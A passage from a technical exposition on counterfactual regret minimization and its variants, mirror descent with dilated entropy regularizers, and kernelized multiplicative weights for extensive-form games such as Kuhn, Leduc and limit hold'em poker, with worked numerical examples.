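| Regret after round 2 | 1/8 | 5/24 | 1/12 | −5/12 |
| Probability in round 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1 | 0 |

Since Player 1 always bets in round 2, betting gains no regret in that round and checking gains −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. The positive regrets are now 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so he bluffs with probability 3/8 in round 3. Kuhn's equilibria allow any probability up to 1/3.

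The average strategy after two rounds bets the Jack with probability 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1. But when facing a bet, it folds the Jack with probability 1/2 rather than 3/4, because round 2 has no weight at Player 1's second decision point, since he never checked his Jack in that round.

### The regret bound

Let $r_t(a)=q^t_j(a)-v^t_j$ be the regret that action *a* gains in round *t*. These gains average to zero under the probabilities the learner used in that round, and regret matching made those probabilities proportional to the positive regrets. Therefore

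$$\sum_a R^{t-1}_j(a)^+\,r_t(a)=0 .$$

In geometric terms, the new regrets are at right angles to the old positive ones, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\sum_a\big(R^t_j(a)^+\big)^2\le\sum_a\big(R^{t-1}_j(a)^++r_t(a)\big)^2=\sum_a\big(R^{t-1}_j(a)^+\big)^2+\sum_a r_t(a)^2 .$$

Let Δ be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game, and *A* the largest number of actions at any decision point. Each round adds at most $A\Delta^2$ to the sum of squares, so after *T* rounds no regret at *j* exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$. Adding this up over the player's decision points, whose number we write as |*J*|, gives

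$$R_T\le|J|\,\Delta\sqrt{AT}.$$

The number of plans, *N*, does not appear in the regret bound. In the 52-card version of Kuhn poker, Player 1 has about 6 × 10²⁴ plans, but |*J*| is 104, *A* is 2 and Δ is 4 chips, so his regret is at most about 588√*T* chips. The sharper decomposition replaces |*J*| in the bound with *m*, the largest number of choices in a plan.

Even so, the bound is loose. It allows for a loss of up to Δ in every round at every decision point, although Player 1 gets a particular card only once in 52 hands on average. The counterfactual values for that card contain the factor 1/52, so its regrets can't exceed $\Delta\sqrt{AT}/52$. Summing over the cards cancels this factor and leaves one term for each of Player 1's two betting situations, the opening and the answer to a bet. The total is 2 × 4 × √(2*T*), or about 11√*T*, for a deck of any size. The number of rounds needed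 for a given accuracy grows with the square of the bound, so this argument reduces that number by a factor of 52², or 2,704. Zinkevich and colleagues prove the general version for poker, where the bound depends on the number of betting sequences but not on how many card combinations the program distinguishes.

The bound also has to hold against an opponent who picks the worst possible payoffs in every round. When CFR plays against itself, the opponent is another learner reducing its own regret, and the payoffs are usually much less adversarial.

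### What CFR+ changed

Oskari Tammelin published CFR+ in 2014. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists three changes that CFR+ makes to CFR: it resets negative regrets to zero after every round, weights round *t* by *t* in the average strategy, and updates the players in turn.

Resetting negative regrets to zero matters when a bad action becomes good. In plain CFR, an action that has done badly for 1,000 rounds has a large negative regret and may need hundreds of good rounds before it is played again. CFR+ plays it again after the first round in which it beats the current strategy. In the example with the Jack, checking would start round 2 with a regret of 0 instead of −1/8 and end it with 1/3, so Player 1 would bluff in round 3 with probability 3/11 instead of 3/8. The Pythagorean argument still applies, and CFR+ has the same bound on its local regrets.

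Weighting round *t* by *t* gives the second half of the rounds three quarters of the total weight, which reduces the influence of the poor early strategies. Experiments suggest that this helps considerably. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found that a plain average generally did far worse than one that favors late rounds much more strongly than CFR+ does.

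Updating in turn means that Player 2 responds to the strategy Player 1 has just computed, not to his previous one. According to Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, this routinely makes convergence one to two orders of magnitude faster. It also breaks the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium, because the payoffs in the two regrets no longer cancel. Player 1's regret compares $x_t$ with $y_t$, but Player 2's compares $x_{t+1}$ with $y_t$. Redoing the sum for the average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, with $\bar x$ taken over the strategies Player 2 responded to, gives

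$$\max_x x^\top U\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top Uy=\frac{R^1_T+R^2_T}{T}-\frac1T\sum_t(x_{t+1}-x_t)^\top U y_t .$$

The last sum measures how much each of Player 1's updates improves his payoff against the strategy he has just faced. Burch and colleagues proved in 2019 that regret matching never lowers this payoff, so the sum can only help.

That repairs the proof but doesn't explain the size of the speedup. Li and Huang tested the popular explanation that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. On a family of two-by-two games, they gave Player 2 the same fresh information as a temporary prediction, without storing it in her regrets. The remaining error was 5 to 154 times larger than with alternating updates, with a median of 29, so it evidently matters whether the information is stored in her regrets, as well as when it arrives.

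Together, the three changes speed up convergence in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rate as about 1/*T* for CFR+, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for plain CFR. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many rounds with CFR+ and a hundred times as many with plain CFR. The 1/*T* rate is an empirical pattern and does not follow from the regret bound.

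### What discounting changed

CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero but keeps positive ones in full, and these can also be misleading. At a decision point with three actions that pay 1, 0 and −1,000 in every round, the learner first plays each with probability 1/3 and earns −333 on average, which leaves the actions with regrets of 334, 333 and −667. It then avoids the third action but divides its play almost equally between the other two. Their payoffs differ by only one unit per round, so regret matching needs about 470 rounds to drop the second action. Resetting negative regrets doesn't help, because both misleading regrets are positive.

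If round *t* counts *t* times as much as round 1, the later evidence outweighs the first round after only about 30 rounds. Brown and Sandholm generalized this idea in 2019 as *discounted CFR*. After round *t*, it multiplies the stored regrets by

$$\frac{t^\alpha}{t^\alpha+1}\ \text{ if they are positive}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{t^\beta}{t^\beta+1}\ \text{ if they are negative,}$$

and gives round *t* the weight $t^\gamma$ in the average strategy. Their recommended setting is *α* = 3/2, *β* = 0 and *γ* = 2, which halves negative regrets in every round and discounts positive ones less and less over time. With the Jack, it lowers the probability of bluffing in round 3 to 3/16. Brown and Sandholm reported that discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game they tested.

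Zhang and colleagues later ran discounted CFR and three other methods on six small games and found no overall winner. Discounted CFR often did well at first, but most of the other methods overtook it when the runs continued until the errors were very small.

### Limit hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues could not run CFR on full limit hold'em in 2007, so they grouped similar card combinations together until the game had 57 million information sets and 1.65 × 10¹² states. This simplified game was still about a hundred times larger than any version solved before. Using a variant of CFR that samples the cards in each round, they needed less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy was exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, but this figure covers only opponents who also played the simplified game. In the full game, programs trained with finer card groupings beat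 those trained with coarser ones, and one of them beat all four of the 2006 competition programs it played.

Eight years later, Bowling and colleagues solved the full game with CFR+, merging only equivalent situations. Their 68.5-day run would have taken a single processor core 900 years. Their program, Cepheus, is exploitable by less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand (in limit hold'em, the big blind equals the small bet). Zinkevich and colleagues had found a way to win 175 thousandths per hand from PsOpti4, part of the program that won the 2006 competition. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand.

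Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because nobody could notice an error this small in a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so even the average result per hand over a lifetime is uncertain by roughly a thousandth of a big blind.

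The general regret bound is too loose to have predicted this success. Each player has half of the 1.4 × 10¹³ merged decision points, and payoffs span a range of 48 big blinds, so after 1,579 rounds the bound on average regret is still more than ten trillion big blinds per hand.

### Recent variants

Most of the newer methods add a prediction. Payoffs often change slowly from one round to the next, so the regrets gained in the last round are a reasonable guess for the coming one. *Predictive CFR+*, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, counts them a second time when it chooses the next strategy, but not in the stored regrets. If $R_j^t(a)$ is the stored regret with negative values reset to zero, the next strategy is proportional to

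$$\big(R^t_j(a)+\lambda\,r_t(a)\big)^+$$

with *λ* = 1. Setting *λ* = 0 gives the local rule of CFR+. Nguyen and colleagues propose *λ* = 1/2, and an earlier variant uses 1/3.

Nguyen and colleagues' November 2026 experiments are the broadest recent comparison of the leading variants. The 15 test games were Kuhn poker, three sizes of Leduc poker, four versions of liar's dice, two of the card game Goofspiel, a pursuit game, a small battleship game and three endgames from no-limit hold'em. All methods used alternating updates and the same averaging rules. The researchers recorded when each method first reduced exploitability to targets of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. They then ranked the methods on the 33 combinations of game and target for which at least three methods reached the target.

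| Method | First place, by time | Top three, by time | First place, by rounds | Top three, by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with *λ* = 1/2 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Prediction with *λ* = 1/3 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Predictive CFR+ (*λ* = 1) | 5 | 21 | 3 | 19 |
| Predictive CFR+ with discounting | 3 | 11 | 6 | 19 |
| Predictive CFR+ with non-shrinking regrets | 0 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| CFR+ with discounting | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

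Ties count for every method involved. Half prediction did best overall, but its advantage varied widely between games. In the pursuit game, full prediction needed 66 times as many rounds as half prediction to reach 10⁻⁶, whereas in battleship half prediction needed 2.5 times as many as full prediction. CFR+ with discounting had the fewest top-three places but was the fastest on all three hold'em endgames, so the experiment supports different choices for poker and board games. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that half prediction converges at a rate of 1/*T*, but only in payoff tables, and the evidence for its use inside CFR is experimental.

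Their comparison leaves out plain CFR and the original CFR+. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) include both in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They searched for a better CFR variant using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. They then compared the winning program with other algorithms, including CFR, CFR+, discounted CFR and predictive CFR+, on 18 games. After 1,000 rounds on each game, the program had the lowest exploitability on 15 and was in the top three on all 18.

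Li and colleagues removed parts of the program and tested it on 14 games that had played no role in the search. Exploitability typically rose about 8-fold without prediction and about 12-fold without the separate discounts for positive and negative regrets. The largest typical increase, about 100-fold, came from removing the rule that leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy, though this is partly because the test allowed only 1,000 rounds.

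## How can gradient methods learn on the whole set of strategies at once?

Gradient methods use a single learner for each player, whereas CFR and its variants divide a player into many small learners. The single learner treats the whole sequence-form strategy $x_t$ as one point in the strategy polytope and moves it a little in every round. The payoff $\langle u_t,x\rangle$ is linear in $x$, so its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is the payoff vector $u_t$. The learner has to follow this direction without leaving the polytope or moving too far in response to a single round.

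### Following the gradient at a price

*Online mirror descent* does both by choosing

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_{x}\Big\{\eta\,\langle u_t,x\rangle-D(x\,\|\,x_t)\Big\},$$

where *x* ranges over the player's strategies, *η* is the learning rate and $D(x\,\|\,x_t)$ is a penalty for distance from the current strategy. Without the penalty, the learner would jump to the best reply to the latest payoffs in every round, and this kind of jumping is what ruins following the leader.

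The penalty comes from a convex function *φ*, the *regularizer*:

$$D(x\,\|\,x')=\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')-\langle\nabla\varphi(x'),x-x'\rangle .$$

This *Bregman divergence* measures how far *φ* at *x* lies above the linear approximation of *φ* taken at *x′*. If *φ* is half the sum of the squared entries, *D* is half the squared Euclidean distance between *x* and *x′*.

For a payoff table, *x* is a probability distribution over options, and a natural choice is $\varphi(x)=\sum_a x(a)\log x(a)$, the negative of the entropy. The learner then maximizes

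$$\sum_a x(a)\Big[\eta\,u_t(a)-\log\frac{x(a)}{x_t(a)}\Big].$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help, which requires the bracket to have the same value for every option. If we call this value log *Z*, we get

$$x_{t+1}(a)=\frac{x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)} .$$

This is multiplicative weights. The maximum itself equals log *Z*, which will be useful for trees.

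### Why Euclidean distance is costly here

With Euclidean distance, each step ends with a projection. This is easy for a single probability distribution. The algorithm subtracts the same number from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the entries sum to 1.

In a tree, the projections are nested, because how much probability the player should send toward decision point *j* depends on the best score she can get from there. Let $V_j(p)$ be that score if her own moves lead to *j* with probability *p*. Under squared distance, $V_j(p)$ is nonlinear in *p*, and its slope is a piecewise-linear function that can have a breakpoint for every sequence below *j*. Farina (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm that passes these slope functions up the tree, but no linear-time algorithm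 is known for the projection.

### Dilated entropy

Hoda, Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm solved this problem in 2010 with a family of regularizers that make $V_j(p)$ exactly proportional to *p*, so one number describes it. They take a regularizer for the action probabilities at each decision point and scale, or *dilate*, it by the player's own probability of getting there. With entropy, this gives

$$\varphi(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\sum_a x_{ja}\log\frac{x_{ja}}{x_{p_j}}=\sum_j\alpha_j\,x_{p_j}\sum_a b_j(a)\log b_j(a),$$

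where $b_j(a)=x_{ja}/x_{p_j}$ is the probability of action *a* at *j*, and the $\alpha_j$ are positive weights. Strictly speaking, this is the negative of a *dilated entropy*, but researchers use the name for the function itself.

Substituting *φ* into the definition of *D*, and using the equations of the sequence form, gives

$$D(x\,\|\,x_t)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,x_{p_j}\sum_a b_j(a)\log\frac{b_j(a)}{b^t_j(a)} .$$

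Changing the action probabilities at *j* therefore costs little if the new strategy rarely leads there.

We can now solve the step from the bottom of the decision tree. At a last decision point, the player faces the same problem as in a payoff table, with the penalty multiplied by $\alpha_j$. The maximum is a logarithm, as before, and it becomes part of the value of the action above. Dividing by *η* to keep everything in units of payoff, we get

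$$q_j(a)=u_t(ja)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}v_{j'},\qquad v_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\eta}\log\sum_a b^t_j(a)\,e^{\eta q_j(a)/\alpha_j},$$

and the new probabilities are

$$b^{t+1}_j(a)\;\propto\;b^t_j(a)\,e^{\eta q_j(a)/\alpha_j}.$$

As in CFR, a second pass from the root down then produces $x_{t+1}$, and the whole update takes linear time.

The value $v_j$ lies between the average that CFR uses and the maximum that a best response uses. It approaches the average when $\eta/\alpha_j$ is small and the maximum when $\eta/\alpha_j$ is large.

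### One step on the game with seven plans

In Farina's small game, Player 1 has seven plans. He first chooses between actions 1 and 2 at decision point A. Action 1 leads to B (actions 3 and 4) or C (actions 5 and 6), depending on Player 2's move, and action 2 leads to D (actions 7, 8 and 9).

Farina gives no payoffs for this game, so suppose that actions 3 and 5 pay two chips, action 7 pays three, and the other final actions pay nothing. Player 2 chooses each of her moves half the time. B and C then each occur in half of the games that start with action 1, so the payoff vector contains 2 × ½ = 1 for actions 3 and 5, 3 for action 7, and 0 elsewhere.

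Mirror descent starts at the strategy with the smallest *φ*. If all weights are 1, this strategy randomizes evenly at B, C and D and plays action 1 with probability 4/7, because four of the seven plans begin with action 1. With a learning rate of log 2, each exponential is a power of 2.

| Decision point | Action | Old probability | Value *q* | Factor 2^*q* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
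| B | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| B | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| C | 6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 7 | 1/3 | 3 | 8 | 4/5 |
| D | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/10 |
| D | 9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/10 |
| A | 1 | 4/7 | 1.17 | 9/4 | 9/19 |
| A | 2 | 3/7 | 1.74 | 10/3 | 10/19 |

At B, the average factor is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, so $v_B=\log_2(3/2)\approx0.58$. C has the same value, so action 1 is worth about 1.17. At D, the average factor is (8 + 1 + 1)/3 = 10/3, so action 2 is worth about 1.74. Multiplying the new probabilities down the tree gives, for example, $x_{D7}=10/19\times4/5=8/19$. Player 1's expected payoff against the same opponent rises from 1 chip to 36/19, or about 1.9.

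CFR would not have changed the probabilities at A in response to this round. Under the old strategy, both opening actions earn 1 on average, so neither gains any regret. Mirror descent moves probability toward action 2 because the value it uses for D already reflects the coming shift toward action 7.

### Strong convexity and the number of rounds

The penalty has to be steep enough to restrain the learner. A regularizer is *strongly convex* with constant *μ* if

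$$D(x\,\|\,x')\ge\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|x-x'\|^2$$

for a chosen way of measuring length, called a *norm*. Its graph is then bowl-shaped with no flat parts, so a move of a given length always costs at least a certain amount.

To see why *μ* matters, compare the learner with any fixed strategy $x^*$. Since $x_{t+1}$ is the best trade-off between payoff and penalty, a standard calculation gives

$$\eta\langle u_t,x^*-x_{t+1}\rangle\le D(x^*\|x_t)-D(x^*\|x_{t+1})-D(x_{t+1}\|x_t).$$

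But in round *t* the learner earned the payoff of $x_t$, not $x_{t+1}$. If the step has length ℓ, and *G* is the most that a payoff vector can gain from a move of length 1, being one step behind costs at most *G*ℓ. Strong convexity makes the last divergence at least *μ*ℓ²/2, and *ηG*ℓ − *μ*ℓ²/2 is never more than *η*²*G*²/(2*μ*). When we add up the rounds, the other two divergences cancel except at the ends. If Ω is the largest divergence from the starting strategy to any other, this leaves

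$$R_T\le\frac{\Omega}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2\,T}{2\mu},$$

and with the best learning rate

$$R_T\le G\sqrt{\frac{2\,\Omega\,T}{\mu}} .$$

Regret per round falls below *ε* after at most $2G^2\Omega/(\mu\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, so doubling Ω/*μ* doubles this bound. Multiplying the whole regularizer by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, because it scales Ω and *μ* equally. To lower the ratio, researchers had to find better weights for the decision points or a better norm.

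### How the analysis improved

Hoda and colleagues proved that dilated regularizers are strongly convex, but *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (2019) points out that they gave no value of *μ* for general trees. Kroer, Waugh, Kılınç-Karzan and Sandholm found the first explicit constants for dilated entropy in 2015. They improved these constants in a 2017 preprint, *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*, which was published in a journal in 2020. The new bound used the size of a single plan instead of the total number of decision points, but it still contained a factor of $2^D$, where *D* is the depth of the player's decision tree.

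This factor comes from the weights. In Farina's version of the construction, they follow the rule

$$\alpha_j=2+2\max_a\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}\alpha_{j'} .$$

In the game with seven plans, this gives a weight of 2 at B, C and D and 10 at A. If a player can stop or continue at each of 20 decision points in a row, the first point has a weight of about two million. The effective learning rate at *j* is $\eta/\alpha_j$, so the learner's strategy at that first point hardly changes.

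Farina, Kroer and Sandholm removed the exponential factor in 2021. Earlier proofs had tested the curvature of dilated entropy in every direction, including directions that lead out of the polytope, where the learner never goes. Passing this unnecessary test required the large weights. The new regularizer, *dilatable global entropy*, is a weighted sum of terms $x_\sigma\log x_\sigma$, one for each sequence, plus a linear part. Its curvature is easy to bound because no term mixes two sequences. Inside the polytope it equals a dilated entropy with weights

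$$\alpha_j=1+\max_a\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}\alpha_{j'},$$

so the same linear-time recursion still computes each step. The first of the 20 stop-or-continue decisions now has a weight of 20.

Fan and colleagues showed in 2024 that every weight can be 1 if the norm is chosen to match the structure of the decision tree. Earlier analyses of entropy used the ordinary ℓ₁ norm, which adds the absolute changes in all sequences. In 52-card Kuhn poker, suppose Player 2 moves one percentage point of probability from one action to the other at each of her 104 decision points. The ℓ₁ norm of this change is 104 × 0.02 = 2.08. But only one of these decision points can come up in any hand, so no opponent could face a change of more than 0.02. The *treeplex norm* of the change is this smaller number. It is calculated from the bottom of the decision tree up, adding the changes across the player's actions and taking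 the largest change across the signals she might observe.

The proof of strong convexity uses the same idea. Once we fix what chance and the opponent do, the player's strategy gives a probability distribution over final outcomes, and ordinary entropy is strongly convex on such distributions with constant 1. This ordinary entropy equals the dilated entropy with each decision point's term multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent allow the player to reach that point. These probabilities are at most 1, so the dilated entropy without them has at least as much curvature. This holds for every opponent, including the one against whom a change in strategy shifts the outcome probabilities most, so *μ* = 1 in the treeplex norm.

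The spread Ω follows from the counting rule for plans. With all weights equal to 1, the largest possible dilated entropy from *j* onward is a number $h_j$ that satisfies

$$e^{h_j}=\sum_a\prod_{j'\in C_{ja}}e^{h_{j'}} .$$

This is the same rule, with $e^{h_j}$ in place of $N_j$. The largest entropy is therefore log *N*, and Ω is at most log *N*. For payoffs between 0 and 1, *G* is at most 1 and the regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\log N}$.

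The next table applies the three bounds to the four-round game with two actions and two signals. Fan and colleagues list these bounds without constant factors. *M* is the tree size, here 16, and *A* is the largest number of actions at a decision point.

| Regularizer | Weight at the first decision | Bound on Ω/*μ* | In the four-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated entropy, 2020 weights | 170 | $2^DM^2\log A$ | 4,096 log 2 |
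| Dilatable global entropy, 2021 | 15 | $M^2\log A$ | 256 log 2 |
| Dilated entropy, all weights 1 | 1 | $\log N$ | 15 log 2 |

The guaranteed number of rounds falls by a factor of 16 and then by a further factor of 17. The last version plays exactly like multiplicative weights on all *N* plans. Soleymani and colleagues have since proved that no learner can improve on its worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

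Such worst-case comparisons can make the older norm look worse than it is. Kroer and colleagues note that under the ℓ₁ norm, the relevant size of the payoff matrix is its largest entry, and each entry is weighted by the probability of the deal. In 52-card Kuhn poker, no entry exceeds 2/2,652 of a chip.

### Gradient methods and CFR on paper

According to the bounds that Farina and colleagues collect, CFR with multiplicative weights at each decision point has regret of order $M\sqrt{T\log A}$. The bound for mirror descent with the 2020 weights was larger by a factor of $2^{D/2}$, and the 2021 regularizer matched CFR's bound. With all weights equal to 1, the bound is at most of order $\sqrt{MT\log A}$, smaller than CFR's by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$.

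Gradient methods have another theoretical advantage in two-player zero-sum games, where specialized versions guarantee an error of order 1/*T* instead of 1/√*T*. In *mirror prox*, published by Nemirovski in 2004, both players first take a trial step. They then compute the payoffs they would face at the trial strategies, return to their starting strategies, and take the real step using those payoffs. The output is the average of the trial strategies. In Nesterov's *excessive gap technique* (EGT), from 2005, each player responds to a smoothed version of the game, where the regularizer makes players shift smoothly between plans instead of switching suddenly. The method gradually reduces the smoothing.

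However, the bounds for these methods depend more heavily on the size of the game than CFR's bound does. Kroer and colleagues therefore expected CFR to remain attractive for finding rough solutions to games with many information sets.

### Measured speed

Early experiments matched that expectation. In the 2015 study, EGT overtook CFR only after a number of rounds, and it did so later in larger versions of Leduc poker.

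Kroer and colleagues reported the opposite with the improved weights. They ran EGT, CFR and CFR+ on Leduc poker with decks of 6, 10, 16 and 30 cards, and compared the total regret of both players after equal numbers of passes over the tree. EGT had lower regret than CFR and CFR+ on all four games throughout the runs.

This result depended on tuning, whereas CFR+ ran without any. The theoretical scale of the regularizer was far too conservative, so the researchers adjusted it by hand, and they chose weights that slightly violated a condition of their proof. The test was also narrow, covering only four sizes of one poker game.

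In Farina's experiments on nine games, the choice of step size mattered more than the improvement in the constants. The experiments compared dilatable global entropy with the 2020 version of dilated entropy and did not include CFR. In liar's dice, dilatable global entropy reduced the largest weight from 65,546 to 1,399. With step sizes close to the theoretical ones, it did better on all nine games, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Even so, after 1,000 rounds of EGT the error was still above 2 on the largest game, a version of battleship with 3.5 million terminal nodes. A variant that tries large steps and undoes them if they break EGT's guarantee brought that error below 0.1. With these larger steps, most of the difference between the two regularizers disappeared after the first hundred or so rounds.

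CFR has kept its lead in practice despite the Leduc result. Farina and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it performs best in most games, and in 2024 Fan and colleagues still described its variants as superior in practice. Kroer and colleagues offer several reasons. CFR+ is simple to program and has no parameters to set, whereas dilated entropy requires exponentials, which need numerical safeguards. CFR can also skip parts of the tree, although later work showed that EGT can too. Kroer and colleagues expect skipping to matter little in poker, where programs can already evaluate many hands together.

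Fan and colleagues describe CFR as also taking gradient steps, but separately at each decision point. In CFR+, adding the latest gains to the stored regrets is the gradient step, and resetting negative values to zero is a Euclidean projection onto the nonnegative numbers. CFR+ needs no learning rate because turning the regrets into probabilities cancels any constant factor in the step size.

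## Can multiplicative weights be run on the exponentially large table after all?

Mirror descent with all weights equal to 1 plays exactly like multiplicative weights on all *N* plans, yet each of its rounds takes only linear time. In 2022, Farina and colleagues showed that multiplicative weights can also be run efficiently. Their *kernelized* version produces the same strategies as multiplicative weights on the table of plans, but takes time linear in the number of the player's sequences. It never stores the plans' weights one by one, because a much shorter list of numbers determines all of them. According to Farina, researchers had long believed that nobody could compute with the normal form of a large tree, which led them to develop specialized algorithms such as CFR.

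### Two forerunners

In 2003, Eiji Takimoto and Manfred Warmuth ran multiplicative weights on all the paths through a directed graph. A graph can have exponentially many paths, but the weight of a path is the product of its edge weights, so a program can sum the weights of all the paths by working through the graph node by node. Farina and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own. If a player never sees a signal, each of her plans is a path from the root of her decision tree to a leaf, so the 2003 method works for her. Signals make a plan branch because it needs a continuation for each possible signal.

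In *Designing Learning Algorithms over the Sequence Form of an Extensive-Form Game* (2017), Manino, Gatti and Restelli rewrote three table-based learning rules to work on sequences. They were motivated partly by Leduc poker, where each player has 337 sequences but about 10¹⁴ plans (exactly 47,125³ for Player 1, by the counting rule). They first found the sequence form of a uniform mixture over all plans by counting the plans that contain each sequence.

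How well the compression worked depended on the rule. In *Cross' learning*, the player shifts her mixture toward the plan she has just played, by a fraction equal to its payoff. This formula is linear, so it works unchanged on sequences. *GIGA*, a gradient method with a Euclidean projection, could be compressed only while every plan had a positive probability, because the projection is no longer linear once a plan drops to zero. *Exp3* is a relative of multiplicative weights for learners who see only the payoff of the plan they played. For this rule, Manino and colleagues stored one total for each plan the learner had used, which adds at most one total per round. This does not work for a learner who sees the full payoff vector, because all *N* weights then change every round.

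### One number per sequence

The payoff of a plan is the sum of the payoffs of its sequences, and the exponential of a sum is a product. After the payoffs of rounds 1 to *t* − 1, the weight of a plan *π* is therefore

$$w_t(\pi)=\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}\sum_{\sigma\in\pi}u_s(\sigma)\Big)=\prod_{\sigma\in\pi}w_t(\sigma),\qquad w_t(\sigma)=\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}u_s(\sigma)\Big).$$

We can leave out the empty sequence, which belongs to every plan and so multiplies all the weights by the same factor. In the four-round game with two actions and two signals, 170 numbers $w_t(\sigma)$ determine the weights of all 32,768 plans, and the learner updates each number with one multiplication per round.

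To turn weights into probabilities, the learner also needs their total,

$$K(w)=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{\sigma\in\pi}w(\sigma),$$

which has one term per plan. Farina and colleagues compute it with a *kernel*. In machine learning, a kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two very long vectors without writing them out. Here the long vectors have one entry per plan, and the kernel of two short vectors *x* and *y*, with one entry per sequence, is

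$$K(x,y)=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{\sigma\in\pi}x(\sigma)\,y(\sigma).$$

The total weight $K(w)$ is the case where every entry of *y* is 1.

The sum over plans factors through the decision tree. Let $K_j$ be the total weight of all continuations from decision point *j* onward. A continuation picks one action and then needs a continuation at every decision point that can follow, so

$$K_j=\sum_a w(ja)\prod_{j'\in C_{ja}}K_{j'},\qquad K(w)=\prod_{j\in C_\varnothing}K_j .$$

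Multiplying out the products gives one term for each combination of continuations. In the game with seven plans, for example, the four plans that start with action 1 have a total weight of

$$w(1)\,\big(w(3)+w(4)\big)\big(w(5)+w(6)\big),$$

which takes two additions and two multiplications. This is the counting rule for plans with a weight attached to each action. If every weight is 1, each plan contributes 1 to the sum and the kernel returns *N*.

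The same method works for other large sets of options, as long as the kernel is quick to evaluate. Farina and colleagues apply it to subsets of a fixed size and to the corners of a cube. Permutations are harder because their kernel is the permanent of a matrix, which computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exactly. Finding the single best permutation is easy, so a fast best response does not guarantee a fast kernel.

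### From the kernel to a strategy

The sequence-form strategy gives each sequence *σ* the share of the total weight that belongs to plans containing *σ*. One way to find this share is to set $y(\sigma)$ to 0 and all other entries of *y* to 1. This removes every plan that contains *σ*, so

$$x_\sigma=1-\frac{K(w,y)}{K(w)} .$$

But this requires a separate pass over the tree for every sequence, which takes quadratic time. The four-round game would need 171 passes over 170 sequences.

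Farina and colleagues reduce this to two passes. Consider all the plans that lead to decision point *j*. Each consists of a continuation from *j* onward and a set of choices elsewhere in the tree, and every combination of the two is a valid plan. The total weight of these plans is therefore $K_j$ times some factor $E_j$ for the choices elsewhere. The plans that also play *a* at *j* have a total weight of $w(ja)\prod_{j'}K_{j'}$ times the same factor. Dividing cancels $E_j$ and leaves the probability of *a* at *j*:

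$$b_j(a)=\frac{x_{ja}}{x_{p_j}}=\frac{w(ja)\prod_{j'\in C_{ja}}K_{j'}}{K_j}.$$

A pass from the bottom of the tree up computes every $K_j$, and a pass down multiplies the probabilities together.

If we multiply these probabilities over all the choices in a plan, the $K_j$ cancel except at the player's first decision points, and the result is $w(\pi)/K(w)$. This is the probability multiplicative weights gives the plan in the table. A player can therefore always produce the mixture over *N* plans by drawing an action independently at each decision point, unlike the mixture in which Player 1 tossed one coin for all three of his possible cards.

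Regret matching on the table lacks this structure because it plays each plan in proportion to its positive regret, and the positive part of a sum does not factor into a product. The kernel method therefore works for multiplicative weights on the table, but not for every learning rule that can be run on a table.

### Two rounds on the game with seven plans

The earlier example of mirror descent used a learning rate of log 2 and payoffs of 1 for actions 3 and 5, 3 for action 7, and 0 for the rest. With this learning rate, each unit of payoff doubles a weight. Now add a second round in which Player 2 always answers action 1 with the move that leads to decision point B. Action 3 is then worth 2, action 5 is worth 0, and action 7 is still worth 3. Listing the plans gives these weights:

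| Plan | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 7 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 19 | 93 |

The kernel method gets the same totals from one number per decision point:

| | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
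| $K_B=w(3)+w(4)$ | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| $K_C=w(5)+w(6)$ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $K_D=w(7)+w(8)+w(9)$ | 3 | 10 | 66 |
| $K_A=K_BK_C+K_D$ | 7 | 19 | 93 |
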